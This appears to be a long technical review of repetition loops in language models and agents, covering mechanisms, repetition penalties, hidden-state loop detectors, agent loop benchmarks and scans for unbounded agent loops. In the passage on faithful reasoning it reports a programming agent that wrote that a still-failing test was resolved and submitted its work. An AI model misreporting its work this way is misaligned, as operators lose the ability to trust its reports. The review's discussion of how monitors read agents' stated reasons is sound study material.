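Researchers have found a more stable neuron-level explanation for one unusual kind of repetition. When asked to repeat a single word many times, some models eventually drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that gets a very large share of the attention in many layers, which seems to help the model write fluently.

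In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in the next layer respond by adding very large values to its hidden state. Those values attract attention in later layers. A long run of one word makes the first attention layer mark later copies as first tokens too. Suppose ten other tokens come first and every token gets equal attention. After 1,000 copies of the word, the ten tokens get only about 1% of the attention, so the attention layer's output is nearly the same as if the word stood alone at the start. The neurons then add very large values to the copies' hidden states as well.

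Zeroing the neurons removed the large values for both the first token and the copies. Yona and colleagues also wrote a patch that holds one of these neurons at its normal level for every token after the first. It stopped the drift in their examples and changed scores on standard tests by less than two percentage points. They found such neurons in four models. In each model, the same neurons responded to several words, although some words didn't trigger them.

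This explanation doesn't cover Gemma's loops, because the effect required about 1,000 copies of a word in Llama 2 and 4,000 in Llama 3, whereas E2B repeated Volans 41 times. The result still shows that a search for neurons can succeed when the behaviour depends on one specific step, such as recognising the start of a text.

### The cost of a repetition penalty

Operators can use a repetition penalty to discourage loops without looking inside the model. The penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. The standard version divides positive scores by a fixed number and multiplies negative ones by it. It applies the same reduction whether a token has appeared once or fifty times, so it penalizes ordinary reuse as much as a loop.

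Suppose the correct next token has already appeared and scores 5.0, while a wrong token that hasn't appeared scores 4.2. A penalty of 1.15 lowers the correct token's score to 4.35, which is still the highest. A penalty of 1.30 lowers it to 3.85, so greedy decoding chooses the wrong token.

Lazaridis and colleagues saw similar damage when they asked E4B 30 times for a long Rust program. Twenty-two responses reached the token limit with a penalty of 1.30, and at least 20 of these contained invented or invalid code. For example, the model replaced the standard command `writeln!` with `writable!`, which doesn't exist. None of the programs had this problem with no penalty or a penalty of 1.15, and 31B wrote clean code at all three settings. The test used only one request, so it doesn't establish that 1.15 is safe for other work.

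### From loops to endless correction

With a higher token limit, the edited versions of the two larger models, 26B and 31B, often failed in another way. The researchers gave both models the three prompts most likely to cause trouble, with thinking on and limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Each row of the table covers 48 responses.

| Model | Repetition penalty | Looped until the limit | Kept correcting itself until the limit | Finished |
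|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, unedited | None | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | None | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B, unedited | 1.15 | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited | 1.15 | 7 | 19 | 22 |
| 26B, unedited | None | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | None | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B, unedited | 1.15 | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited | 1.15 | 14 | 2 | 32 |

Without a penalty, the edits reduced loops in both models, but fewer answers finished. The models wrote things like "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over", then returned to the same uncertain fact in new words. This is a stall, so the lower loop counts overstate the improvement. The researchers suggest that the models didn't know some of the facts, such as an episode title, and edits against repetition can't supply them. A penalty of 1.15 helped more responses finish, especially from the 26B model, but didn't eliminate the problem.

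The edit may also have removed a useful check. With the lower limit and no penalty, the unedited 31B model completed the list of constellations in five of eight responses, after checking the last letters of the alphabet. The edited model completed the list in only one response. In the others, it skipped the check and never finished.

Stopping a loop didn't guarantee an answer in Qwen3.5-4B either. The team compared an edit to 100 of its neurons with Liquid AI's training method, which targets the token where a loop begins. Liquid AI's own detector flagged 181 of 400 responses as loops at first, 104 after the edit and none after training. But after training, 113 of the 181 prompts that had originally caused loops still produced responses that ran to the token limit. Across all 400 prompts, the number of responses that ended normally rose from 95 to 166 with the edit and to 189 with training.

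When the team trained Qwen for the full planned period instead of stopping early, its score on school maths problems fell from 88% to 15%. Liquid AI had also seen this kind of damage from training for too long. On E4B, the method produced far fewer training examples, and it fixed four loops but caused four others.

The researchers also tried to stop the endless corrections directly by switching off experts in 26B that were active during them. This removed the tight loops late in long responses, but it made the model loop in five of eight responses to the Pokémon prompt, which hadn't caused loops before. The same experts may also take part in the ordinary checking a model needs to get a long list right.

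## LoopBench: predicting a loop from a model's internal states

An operator can also watch a model's hidden states for signs that a loop is coming, without changing the model's weights. In *Circular Reasoning*, a paper from January 2026, Zenghao Duan, Liang Pang and colleagues collected problems that often make reasoning models loop, recorded the models' internal states, and built a detector from those recordings. The detector raised an alarm before most loops, but also in about three in ten runs that never looped.

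### Problems that cause loops

LoopBench has 700 problems, 100 of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The others are the Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of disks between rods), puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, path planning on a grid, and deductions about what a group of logicians know. GPT-5 wrote the problems, and each model was given an added instruction to show every step.

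A numerical loop is a block of digits that repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. A statement loop is a sentence or group of sentences that keeps recurring. In the results selected here, the open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty of 1.1. The last three models ran through their providers' services with default settings and thinking turned on.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
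|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 24.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.7% | 8.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 18.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is not a reasoning model. Models without reasoning training had many numerical loops, but none of the open ones had statement loops in more than 3% of runs. The rates also depend heavily on the problems, since no open model looped on more than 10% of the 2025 AIME problems under the same settings. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the Gemma 4 results show that newer models still loop.

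Some numerical loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues say they chose the 500-token limit because no problem requires more than 500 digits, but one of their sample problems asks for 700 decimal places of √99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. In a model that treats each digit as a token, the 700 zeros in the correct answer would count as a loop.

Two of the statement loops in the paper began after the model had reached the right conclusion. In one puzzle, twelve people make claims about who is lying. Qwen3-32B found two valid solutions, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. It then wrote that such puzzles normally have one solution, so it must have made a mistake, and kept looking for another approach. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was given a Tower of Hanoi problem in which disks 1 and 2 each move exactly once. This is impossible, because the smaller disk has to reach the target rod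 first and then blocks the other. The model wrote that the problem might be impossible, then that it might be missing an insight, and repeated this passage until the end of the transcript.

### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less within the Qwen and OpenThinker groups, as the star-graph section reported. Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and looping. Their own figures suggest that the answer depends on the type of loop:

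| Model | Statement loops, temperature 0.1 | Statement loops, temperature 0.6 | Numerical loops, temperature 0.1 | Numerical loops, temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4% | 44.9% | 30.6% | 17.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.1% | 37.1% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4% | 36.0% | 21.4% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3% | 10.4% | 25.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.1% | 5.4% | 29.6% | 22.0% |
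| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 4.3% | 33.4% | 26.4% |

In both families, the smallest model had the most statement loops, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues. In Qwen3, numerical loops became more common as model size increased. At temperature 0.6 the two trends nearly cancelled out, and the three Qwen3 models had total loop rates of 29%, 27% and 31%.

The choice of tasks could therefore explain much of the disagreement. AIME problems don't ask for hundreds of digits, so a model has little opportunity for a numerical loop. It isn't clear why larger Qwen3 models had more of these loops. They may get further into a long calculation before stopping, or they may write more correct answers that happen to repeat.

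Decoding settings also affect the results. Pipis and colleagues reported their largest differences at temperature 0, without the repetition penalty that Duan and colleagues used. At temperature 1, statement loops fell to 3.9% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 2.2% in the 32B version, which leaves little difference to measure. But numerical loops in Phi-4-reasoning rose from 19.7% at temperature 0.1 to 38.9% at temperature 1, so a higher temperature doesn't always reduce looping.

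Comparing models from different families also hides the effect of size, because their training differs. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B are the same size, but their total rates at temperature 0.6 were 15% and 41%.

Other studies found mixed effects of model size. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller models started looping sooner when working with long texts. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports that word-for-word loops were most visible in the two largest Gemma 4 models, which suggests that size affected the kind of loop in those models.

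### How a loop develops

Duan and colleagues studied how loops develop, mainly in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. To find repeated meaning, they averaged the final-layer hidden states over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. In the statement loops they plotted, the model began to cycle through the same few clusters before it repeated any wording. Typical sentences in these clusters were "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." Pipis and colleagues also saw meaning repeat before wording in the letter-pairing problem, where the model derived one fact several times in different words before it repeated a sentence exactly.

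Duan and colleagues compared 50 runs that looped with 50 that didn't. In the looping runs, words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" became more frequent just before the exact repetition started and received a larger share of the model's attention.

When the exact repetition starts, entropy falls sharply. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options:

H = −Σ p log p

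The four actions in the first booking example had probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, which gives an entropy of 0.96. If one action had 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy would be 0.17. In a loop, the entropy approaches 0 because the next token is almost certain.

The hidden states also become nearly identical from one cycle to the next. Duan and colleagues compared the hidden states of the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, in successive cycles. After several cycles they pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity near 1), and the distance between them fell almost to zero. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies a similar measure to loops in GPT-2.

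Most of the attention goes to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. As repeats fill the recent text, they receive a growing share of the attention.

### What sustains a loop

These measurements show what accompanies a loop, but Duan and colleagues also conclude that attention to words like "Wait" drives statement loops. They didn't change the attention to see whether the loops stopped. A model stuck on a problem will write "Wait" more often, and more copies of a word will tend to receive more attention, whether or not that attention causes the loop. The nearly identical hidden states may also be a result of the loop, since we would expect them when the recent text is nearly identical.

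Xu and colleagues did intervene, using a method called LoopGuard. A transformer normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. LoopGuard detects repeated text and deletes its stored entries, so later tokens can no longer attend to it. They tested it on a different collection, also called LoopBench, of long documents with prompts designed to cause loops. On a task that required strictly formatted output, Qwen3-1.7B looped in every run without LoopGuard and in 1.3% of runs with it. Deleting stored entries throughout the run, instead of waiting for repetition, still left 79.8% of runs looping.

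This is good evidence that access to the repeated text sustains these loops. Removing the repeats may not explain the whole effect, because LoopGuard also thins out older entries. LoopGuard intervened 4.8 times per run on average, so one deletion was often not enough. The loop rate counts only runs that nearly reached the 2,500-token limit, so it would miss a run that repeated itself for a while and then stopped.

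The sampling method can also keep a model in a loop. Top-p sampling, which Anthropic used for Claude in the 2025 case, chooses only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that if p is 0.9 and the loop's next token has a probability of 0.9 or more, no other token can be chosen. Suppose a repeated sentence has 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. Ordinary sampling would repeat the whole sentence 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), while top-p sampling would always repeat it.

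Chen and Wang ran eleven open models on sentences repeated up to 200 times. With p at 0.9, top-p sampling removed every alternative to the repeated text throughout the last ten repetitions in 71% to 100% of passages, depending on the model and type of text. Without top-p, every passage had an alternative. A fixed penalty on the repeated token only raises the probability that token must reach before top-p removes the alternatives. Subtracting 2 from the token's score, for example, raises that probability from 0.9 to 0.985.

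Duan and colleagues attribute the loops that persist at temperature 1 to a strong bias in the models. But they used top-p sampling with p = 0.9 in that setting, which may have excluded less likely tokens that could have ended the loops.

### Adding up the warning signs

The detector targets statement loops only. It starts with a linear classifier trained to tell sentences in established loops from normal reasoning. For each new sentence i, it takes the average final-layer hidden state hᵢ and computes a score:

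xᵢ = wᵀhᵢ + b

The classifier learns w and b in training, and a positive score means that the sentence resembles a loop. A single high score could be a fluke, so the detector keeps a running total called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in runs that don't loop. The total grows while scores stay above r, shrinks when they fall below it, and never drops below 0. The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for a set number of sentences in a row.

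Suppose the restaurant's assistant is working out what "Seven, please" means. In this invented example, r is 0.2, the threshold is 1.2, and an alarm needs two sentences in a row. (The real detector needs three to five, depending on the model.)

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Total S | Above 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, is seven the time?" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No |
| "A table is free at seven." | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0 | No |
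| "But maybe she meant seven guests." | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| "Let me read her message again." | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 | Yes |
| "Wait, maybe seven is the time." | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Yes, alarm |

The first doubt has no lasting effect because the assistant makes progress in the next sentence. The alarm goes off after three hesitant sentences in a row, even though the assistant has not repeated any sentence word for word.

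A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but later warnings. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains this tradeoff for a CUSUM rule that stops a model once its reasoning has settled. Duan and colleagues set each model's threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the largest total seen in 50 normal runs of that model.

### How many alarms are correct

The team tested eight models with greedy decoding, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal runs for each. Early detection is the share of looping runs with an alarm before the exact repetition began. False positives are the share of normal runs with an alarm. Because both rates count whole runs, they can be used to calculate how often an alarm would be right, which the last column shows for a deployed system in which 5% of runs loop.

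| Model | Early detection | False positives | Average warning, sentences | Average warning, tokens | Correct alarms if 5% loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.74 | 0.24 | 44.1 | 1,664 | 14.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 46.2 | 1,872 | 10.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.76 | 0.28 | 48.9 | 1,865 | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.72 | 0.30 | 36.5 | 1,306 | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.30 | 44.6 | 1,815 | 10.1% |
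| gpt-oss-20B | 0.76 | 0.32 | 51.4 | 1,751 | 11.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.74 | 0.28 | 40.5 | 1,421 | 12.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.72 | 0.26 | 42.1 | 1,456 | 12.7% |

If 50 of 1,000 Phi-4-reasoning runs loop, the detector gives early warning of 0.74 × 50 = 37 of them and raises false alarms in 0.28 × 950 = 266 normal runs. Only 37 of the 303 alarms, or about 12%, are correct. Even if the detector also raised late alarms in the other 13 looping runs, only 16% of all alarms would come from runs that loop.

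The share of the detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common loops are. It would be 73% in a balanced test set, where half the runs loop, but 2.6% if only 1% of runs loop. The detector is therefore most useful on tasks that cause many loops, and an operator would need to measure the loop rate on real requests before relying on it.

The false positive rate, which Duan and colleagues call low, was low only compared with that of a version that raised an alarm as soon as the total crossed the threshold. That version gave false alarms in 40–62% of normal runs. The differences in rate between the models mean little. If a test used exactly 50 normal runs, a rate of 28% would mean 14 false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 42%.

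The false positive rates of 24–34% are also surprisingly high given the calibration. If the threshold is higher than the largest total in 50 normal runs, a new run of the same kind should exceed it at most about 1 time in 51, or 2%. Probably either the test runs differed from the calibration runs, or "largest total" means something narrower than the maximum over all 50.

Some of the early detections may be due to chance. Any alarm before the repetition counts as a success, so a detector that went off at random in 28% of runs would "predict" 28% of loops. The warning times are averages over successful predictions only, and they may include a few alarms that came very early for unrelated reasons.

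### Recognising a loop and predicting one

The same kind of classifier distinguished established statement loops from normal reasoning with at least 98% accuracy in every model tested. Predicting a loop is harder because the model hasn't started repeating itself yet. At that point, its hidden states reflect doubt and self-correction ("Wait, let me check again"), which also occur in runs that go on to succeed.

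The chance of a wrong flag also grows with the length of the run. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.3% of normal sentences, and these errors are independent. In a run of 300 normal sentences, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 59%. The running total is meant to filter out such isolated errors, but it can't filter out a long stretch of normal hesitation.

Work on later models has also focused on recognising existing repetition. *Speculative Probing* (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of three Qwen3.5 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B. The classifiers recognised repetitive reasoning with 82.5–91.5% accuracy on a balanced test. The reasoning came from another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, so the result doesn't show whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict its own loops.

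### Access and responses to an alarm

To use the detector, an operator needs the model's final-layer hidden states as the model generates text. An operator running an open model on its own servers can get them, but a customer of a commercial model normally receives only text. The operator also needs examples of loops from the same model to train and test the classifier, so building a detector is hard if the model rarely loops. Duan and colleagues left out models with fewer than 50 loops.

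Other detectors need less access to the model. Xu and colleagues' detector uses the text and the probability of the most likely token. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) counts expressions of uncertainty in the text. The operator chooses what share of ordinary questions the method may stop by mistake, and setting that limit requires sample runs from the operator's own model.

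After an alarm, the system can tell the model to finish. Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" and measured how often the model ended its reasoning within 4,000 tokens. They compared inserting it after a sentence had repeated three times with inserting it at the early alarm:

| Model | After three repeats | At the early alarm |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.80 | 0.88 |
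| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.58 | 0.66 |

All eight models did slightly better with the early alarm, but with 50 loops per model, the gains are one to four runs each. Counting repeats, which needs no access to hidden states, already gave most of the benefit. The measure also doesn't include whether the final answer was right. An instruction to conclude might have been enough for the puzzle in which Qwen3-32B had already found both solutions, but it can't supply a step the model never found.

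The system can also delete part of the text and let the model try again. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) does this when hidden states at paragraph breaks show that the model is already repeating itself. It reports much shorter output with little loss of quality. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) returns to an earlier point in the text and generates again from there.

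An operator who controls only the sampler can use a penalty that grows with each repeat. The DRY method applies such a penalty to long matches, but it restarts its count at every line break, colon or quotation mark, so it misses many loops in lists and structured records. Chen and Wang added a second penalty that counts how often the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 structured outputs, loops fell from 167 to 34, and the number that ran to the length limit fell from 150 to zero. DRY lowered accuracy on maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, while the counting penalty alone preserved it.

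Operators should consider false alarms when choosing how to respond to a predicted loop. If the restaurant's assistant transferred every flagged conversation to staff, and 5% of conversations looped, it would make about seven unnecessary transfers for each loop correctly predicted at Phi-4-reasoning's rates. It would be less disruptive to start checking the text for repeats after an early alarm, and interrupt the assistant only if the check finds them. This would give up some of the warning time, but the assistant could finish most of the wrongly flagged conversations.

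## Tool-using agents: repeated failed actions and missing stop conditions

A loop in a model's reasoning wastes text and time, but a looping agent can also send the same message or book the same table again. Agent loops are easier to observe than those in LoopBench because they appear in the log of actions and results, which can be read without access to the model's hidden states. An agent may loop because the model keeps choosing the same action, because the program around it has no rule for stopping, or for both reasons.

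### Measuring loops from a log

*TIDE* (2026) measures how much of an agent's activity consists of loops. It treats a run as a path through the states of an environment, such as the possible arrangements of blocks in a puzzle. A cycle is a stretch of actions that starts and ends in the same state without visiting any other state twice. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one. A cycle counts as a loop if it exactly repeats the cycle just before it. The loop ratio is

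LR = actions in loops / all actions

Suppose the restaurant's agent takes ten actions. Four of them submit a booking with an invalid date, and each leaves everything unchanged. In another four, the agent opens the page about the terrace, goes back, opens it again and goes back again. The first failed booking and the first visit to the page are cycles but not loops, since an agent may need to try something once to find out that it doesn't help. The other three bookings and the two actions in the second visit are loop actions. That makes five of the ten, so the loop ratio is 50%.

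The paper tested 17 models on five text-based tasks: stacking blocks, crossing a grid with holes in it, solving Sudoku puzzles, doing household chores in a simulation and shopping on a simulated website. These are some of the loop ratios:

| Model | Shopping | Sudoku | Grid | Household | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 15.7% | 63.3% | 10.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.7% | 22.5% | 32.0% | 0.3% | 15.8% |
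| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 5.7% | 4.2% | 37.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 35.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In most of *TIDE*'s comparisons, the larger model in a family looped less. The paper calls this pattern consistent, but the larger Qwen3 model looped slightly more on the grid and the household chores. Looping also varied greatly by task. Phi-4-reasoning hardly looped on the grid but spent over a third of its actions on the shopping task in loops.

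Avoiding loops did not guarantee success. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a loop ratio of 0.0% on the shopping task but completed only 41% of the purchases. Models that looped often did not always do worse, either. Phi-4-reasoning, which looped often, completed 22.6% of the purchases, while a Qwen3 reasoning model with a loop ratio of only 0.7% completed 21.0%. On the grid, the four models that the paper plotted tended to do worse on tasks where they looped more. This correlation does not show that looping caused the worse results, because an agent that solves a task in a few steps has little time to loop.

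Agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen looped more often. In recorded runs on OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 36.8% for GPT-4o paired with a smaller model that located things on the screen. For most of these agents, about half of the loop actions were clicks, which suggests they often missed a button and tried again in the same place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 21.6% on a similar collection of Windows tasks.

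The paper also describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as exceptionally robust to loops. On a score from 0 to 100 that rewards solving more tasks and solving them sooner, Claude got 9.0 in OSWorld runs without loops and 6.9 in runs with them. Another agent, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, got 26.3 without loops and 5.3 with them. But Claude's score without loops was already low, so the score could not fall by much.

In the text tasks, two actions count as the same in the loop ratio only if their text is identical, so an agent that rewords a failed search can avoid being counted. But an agent that correctly waits for a payment would have a high loop ratio, because it keeps checking a state that hasn't changed.

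The models' choices had lower entropy on loop steps, which *TIDE* interprets as overconfidence. The repetition itself could have lowered the entropy, since entropy also fell in the LoopBench runs once exact repetition began.

The researchers tested how much the history helps by giving the agents only the task and the latest observation. On the grid, where the observation contains everything the agent needs, Phi-4-reasoning's score rose from 48.8 to 70.7. On the household chores, most models scored close to zero without the history, because they had to remember where they had seen things. Deleting the history therefore won't fix every agent that gets stuck. Keeping only recent turns may be a reasonable compromise, since most of the history's benefit came from the last five turns.

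### Continuing a loop that has already started

To test whether an agent can get out of a loop, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, gave models a history that already contained one. They ran agents on web tasks and used a program to find runs with repeated actions. They then checked by hand that the agent, not the website, was at fault, and saved the complete input after the third or sixth repetition. Each model received this input and chose one next action at temperature 0.

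Another model, o4-mini, graded the responses. It gave the top score to responses that acknowledged the repetition and tried something else, a middle score to those that tried something else without mentioning the repetition, and zero to those that repeated the action without acknowledging the loop.

| Model | Responses scored zero |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 31.2% |
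| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 59.1% |

These models are now old. The test measures how often a model continues a loop, so the percentages are not loop rates in normal use. The loop ratio also depends on how often a model starts a loop. The saved histories came from models such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, so a tested model had to respond as if it had repeated the action three times, even if it would never have done so itself.

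The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human scores on 75.6% of a sample of 160 responses covering all the benchmark's error types. For responses that deserved a zero, agreement was 78.9%. A program could check without error whether an action is identical to the previous one, but it couldn't decide whether the model had acknowledged the loop.

### When false observations went with fewer loops

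Zenkri and Brock (2026) found in *Probing an Embodied LLM* that an agent sometimes did better with wrong information. The agent had to solve a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, or joints, each of which could block others. It chose one joint at a time and had 20 attempts to free the last one.

In the physical version, a robot arm carried out the actions chosen by OpenAI's o1. The model received a camera image, an image with depth information or an exact description of every joint's position. It solved eight out of ten puzzles with each type of input. It had solved all eight by the 11th attempt with plain images and by the 15th with exact descriptions. The model misjudged the result of its own action in about 22% of steps with plain images and 5% with exact descriptions.

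Zenkri and Brock ran 210 simulated puzzles with GPT-4o to test whether such mistakes could help. After each action, the simulator reported the opposite of the true result with a fixed probability. With no false reports, the agent solved 7 of 30 puzzles (23.3%). Success peaked at about 67% when 40% of the reports were false, and fell at higher rates.

One possible reason is that false reports break up repetition. If the agent pulls a blocked joint, nothing moves, and it receives the same description again. A false report changes the input and may lead the model to try another joint. About 80% of puzzles had an action loop when there were no false reports, and the share was roughly a quarter lower when 40% of reports were false.

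The link between loops and failure is weaker than it looks, because the study counted as a loop any sequence of three or more actions that appeared twice in a run. With only four joints, an agent choosing at random would repeat such a sequence in about three-quarters of 20-step runs, but in fewer than one in five 10-step runs. An agent that solves the puzzle early has fewer chances to repeat a sequence, so much of the drop in loops could be a result of greater success rather than its cause.

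Zenkri and Brock regard the better results as a side effect of errors, not a sign of better reasoning. A simulated strategy based on how people solve such puzzles solved all of them with accurate information, so accurate information was not itself the obstacle. False reports would be a dangerous remedy in a booking system, because an agent told that a rejected reservation had succeeded would tell the customer that she has a table.

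### Whether the written reasoning explains the action

Many agents write a short reason before each action. An operator could read these reasons to find out why an agent keeps repeating itself, but a transcript from *MIRAGE-Bench* shows why that may not work. An agent is looking for an order from April 2023 in a customer's order history:

| Step | Written reason | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Go to page 2 | Click element 1492 |
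| 3 | Go back to page 1 | Click element 1492 |
| 4 | Go to page 2 | Click element 1492 |
| Next | Check page 1 | Click element 1492 |

The agent's reasons named two different pages, but the same click can't lead to both, and the page it was on had no element 1492. Because the action stayed the same when the stated destination changed, the destination can't have determined which element the agent chose. The agent more likely copied the click from its history, since Gumaan found that the text of a failed call makes a small model more likely to write it again.

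The word "faithful" has two meanings here. Zhang and colleagues call an action unfaithful if it conflicts with the agent's instructions, history or observations. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. An agent can be faithful in one sense but not the other. In another case from the benchmark, a programming agent ran a test that still showed an error, wrote that the error was resolved, and submitted its work. The statement was false, but it may well have been the agent's real reason for submitting.

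A model's stated reasons can also leave out something that influenced its action. When a model tried something else without mentioning the repetition, Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was responding to the earlier failures or had switched by coincidence, so they gave it the middle score. If that score is worth half the top one, the published averages imply that GPT-4o did this in about 17% of cases.

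In the 2026 robot experiment, the o1 model had to describe its observation and give a reason with every choice. Even when it received the exact position of each joint, it wrongly described the result of its last action six times, in four of the ten puzzles. An operator reading only these descriptions would have been misled about what the model had received. The study doesn't show whether the model's next choice depended on its mistaken description or on the correct data.

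A test could change the reason and the history separately. In the order example, a researcher could keep the three failed clicks but replace the latest reason with "That link doesn't work, so I'll use the search box." If the agent still clicks element 1492, the written reason has little influence on the action. The researcher could then restore the original reason and remove the repeated clicks. If the agent now chooses a different element, the history influences the choice more than the reason does.

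Until someone runs such tests on a particular agent, a monitor should not rely only on the reasons the agent gives. In the order example, comparing the actions would have revealed the loop by step 4, even though the agent gave a new reason each time.

### When the model decides whether the program stops

An agent can repeat a failed action only if the surrounding program keeps calling the model for another action. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that could do this without limit, a problem they call an infinite agentic loop. Their tool, IAL-Scan, examines a program's source code without running it.

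Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project. One of its functions sends requests to models from the company Moonshot and handles web searches. Simplified, it works like this:

```
finish_reason = none

while finish_reason is none or "tool_calls":
    reply = ask_model(messages)
    finish_reason = reply.finish_reason

    for each tool call in reply:
        if the tool is web search:
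            add the reply and the search request to messages
        else:
            leave the inner loop

return reply
```

The model returns a finish reason with each reply. If the reason is "tool_calls", the program adds the search request to the messages and calls the model again. The program stops only when the model returns a different reason. The model normally does so after a few searches, but the function doesn't guarantee this because it sets no limit on searches or time.

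Hou and colleagues point out that the last instruction inside the loop exits only the inner loop, not the outer one. The program can therefore get stuck in another way. If the model calls a tool other than web search, the program adds nothing to the messages, but the finish reason is still "tool_calls", so the program sends exactly the same messages again. With greedy decoding, the model would normally make the same call every time.

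Web searches cause a different problem, because each one makes the next request longer. If the first request has c tokens and each round adds d, the total number of input tokens after n rounds is

T = nc + d × n(n − 1) / 2

Suppose the first request has 2,000 tokens and each round adds 500. The model processes 712,500 tokens in 50 rounds and 2,675,000 in 100, so doubling the number of rounds nearly quadruples the total.

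Another example is a customer-service assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. In a third project, a planning program retries whenever it can't read the model's plan or a check rejects it, with no limit on retries, time or tokens.

### What 68 confirmed failures say about the rest

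IAL-Scan first converts a program into a list of facts, such as where it calls a model, adds to the history or sets a limit. It then connects these facts into a graph and looks for cycles, which are groups of steps that can lead the program back to where it started. This includes returns that the code doesn't spell out, as when a framework (a software library for building agents) passes a tool's result back to the model. IAL-Scan keeps the cycles that can repeatedly call a model, run a tool or lengthen the history, and checks whether a limit covers the whole of each one. Finally, GPT-5.5 filters out candidates that look harmless.

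Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects built with eight agent frameworks. It found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the filter reduced these to 74 findings. Two researchers read the code for each finding and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. In the other six findings, they found a limit that the tool had missed, such as a cap of two tool calls. The most common failures were unlimited retries (17), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

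The precision is the share of findings that were correct:

precision = 68 / (68 + 6) = 91.9%

To know how many failures the tool missed, we need its recall:

recall = 68 / (68 + missed failures)

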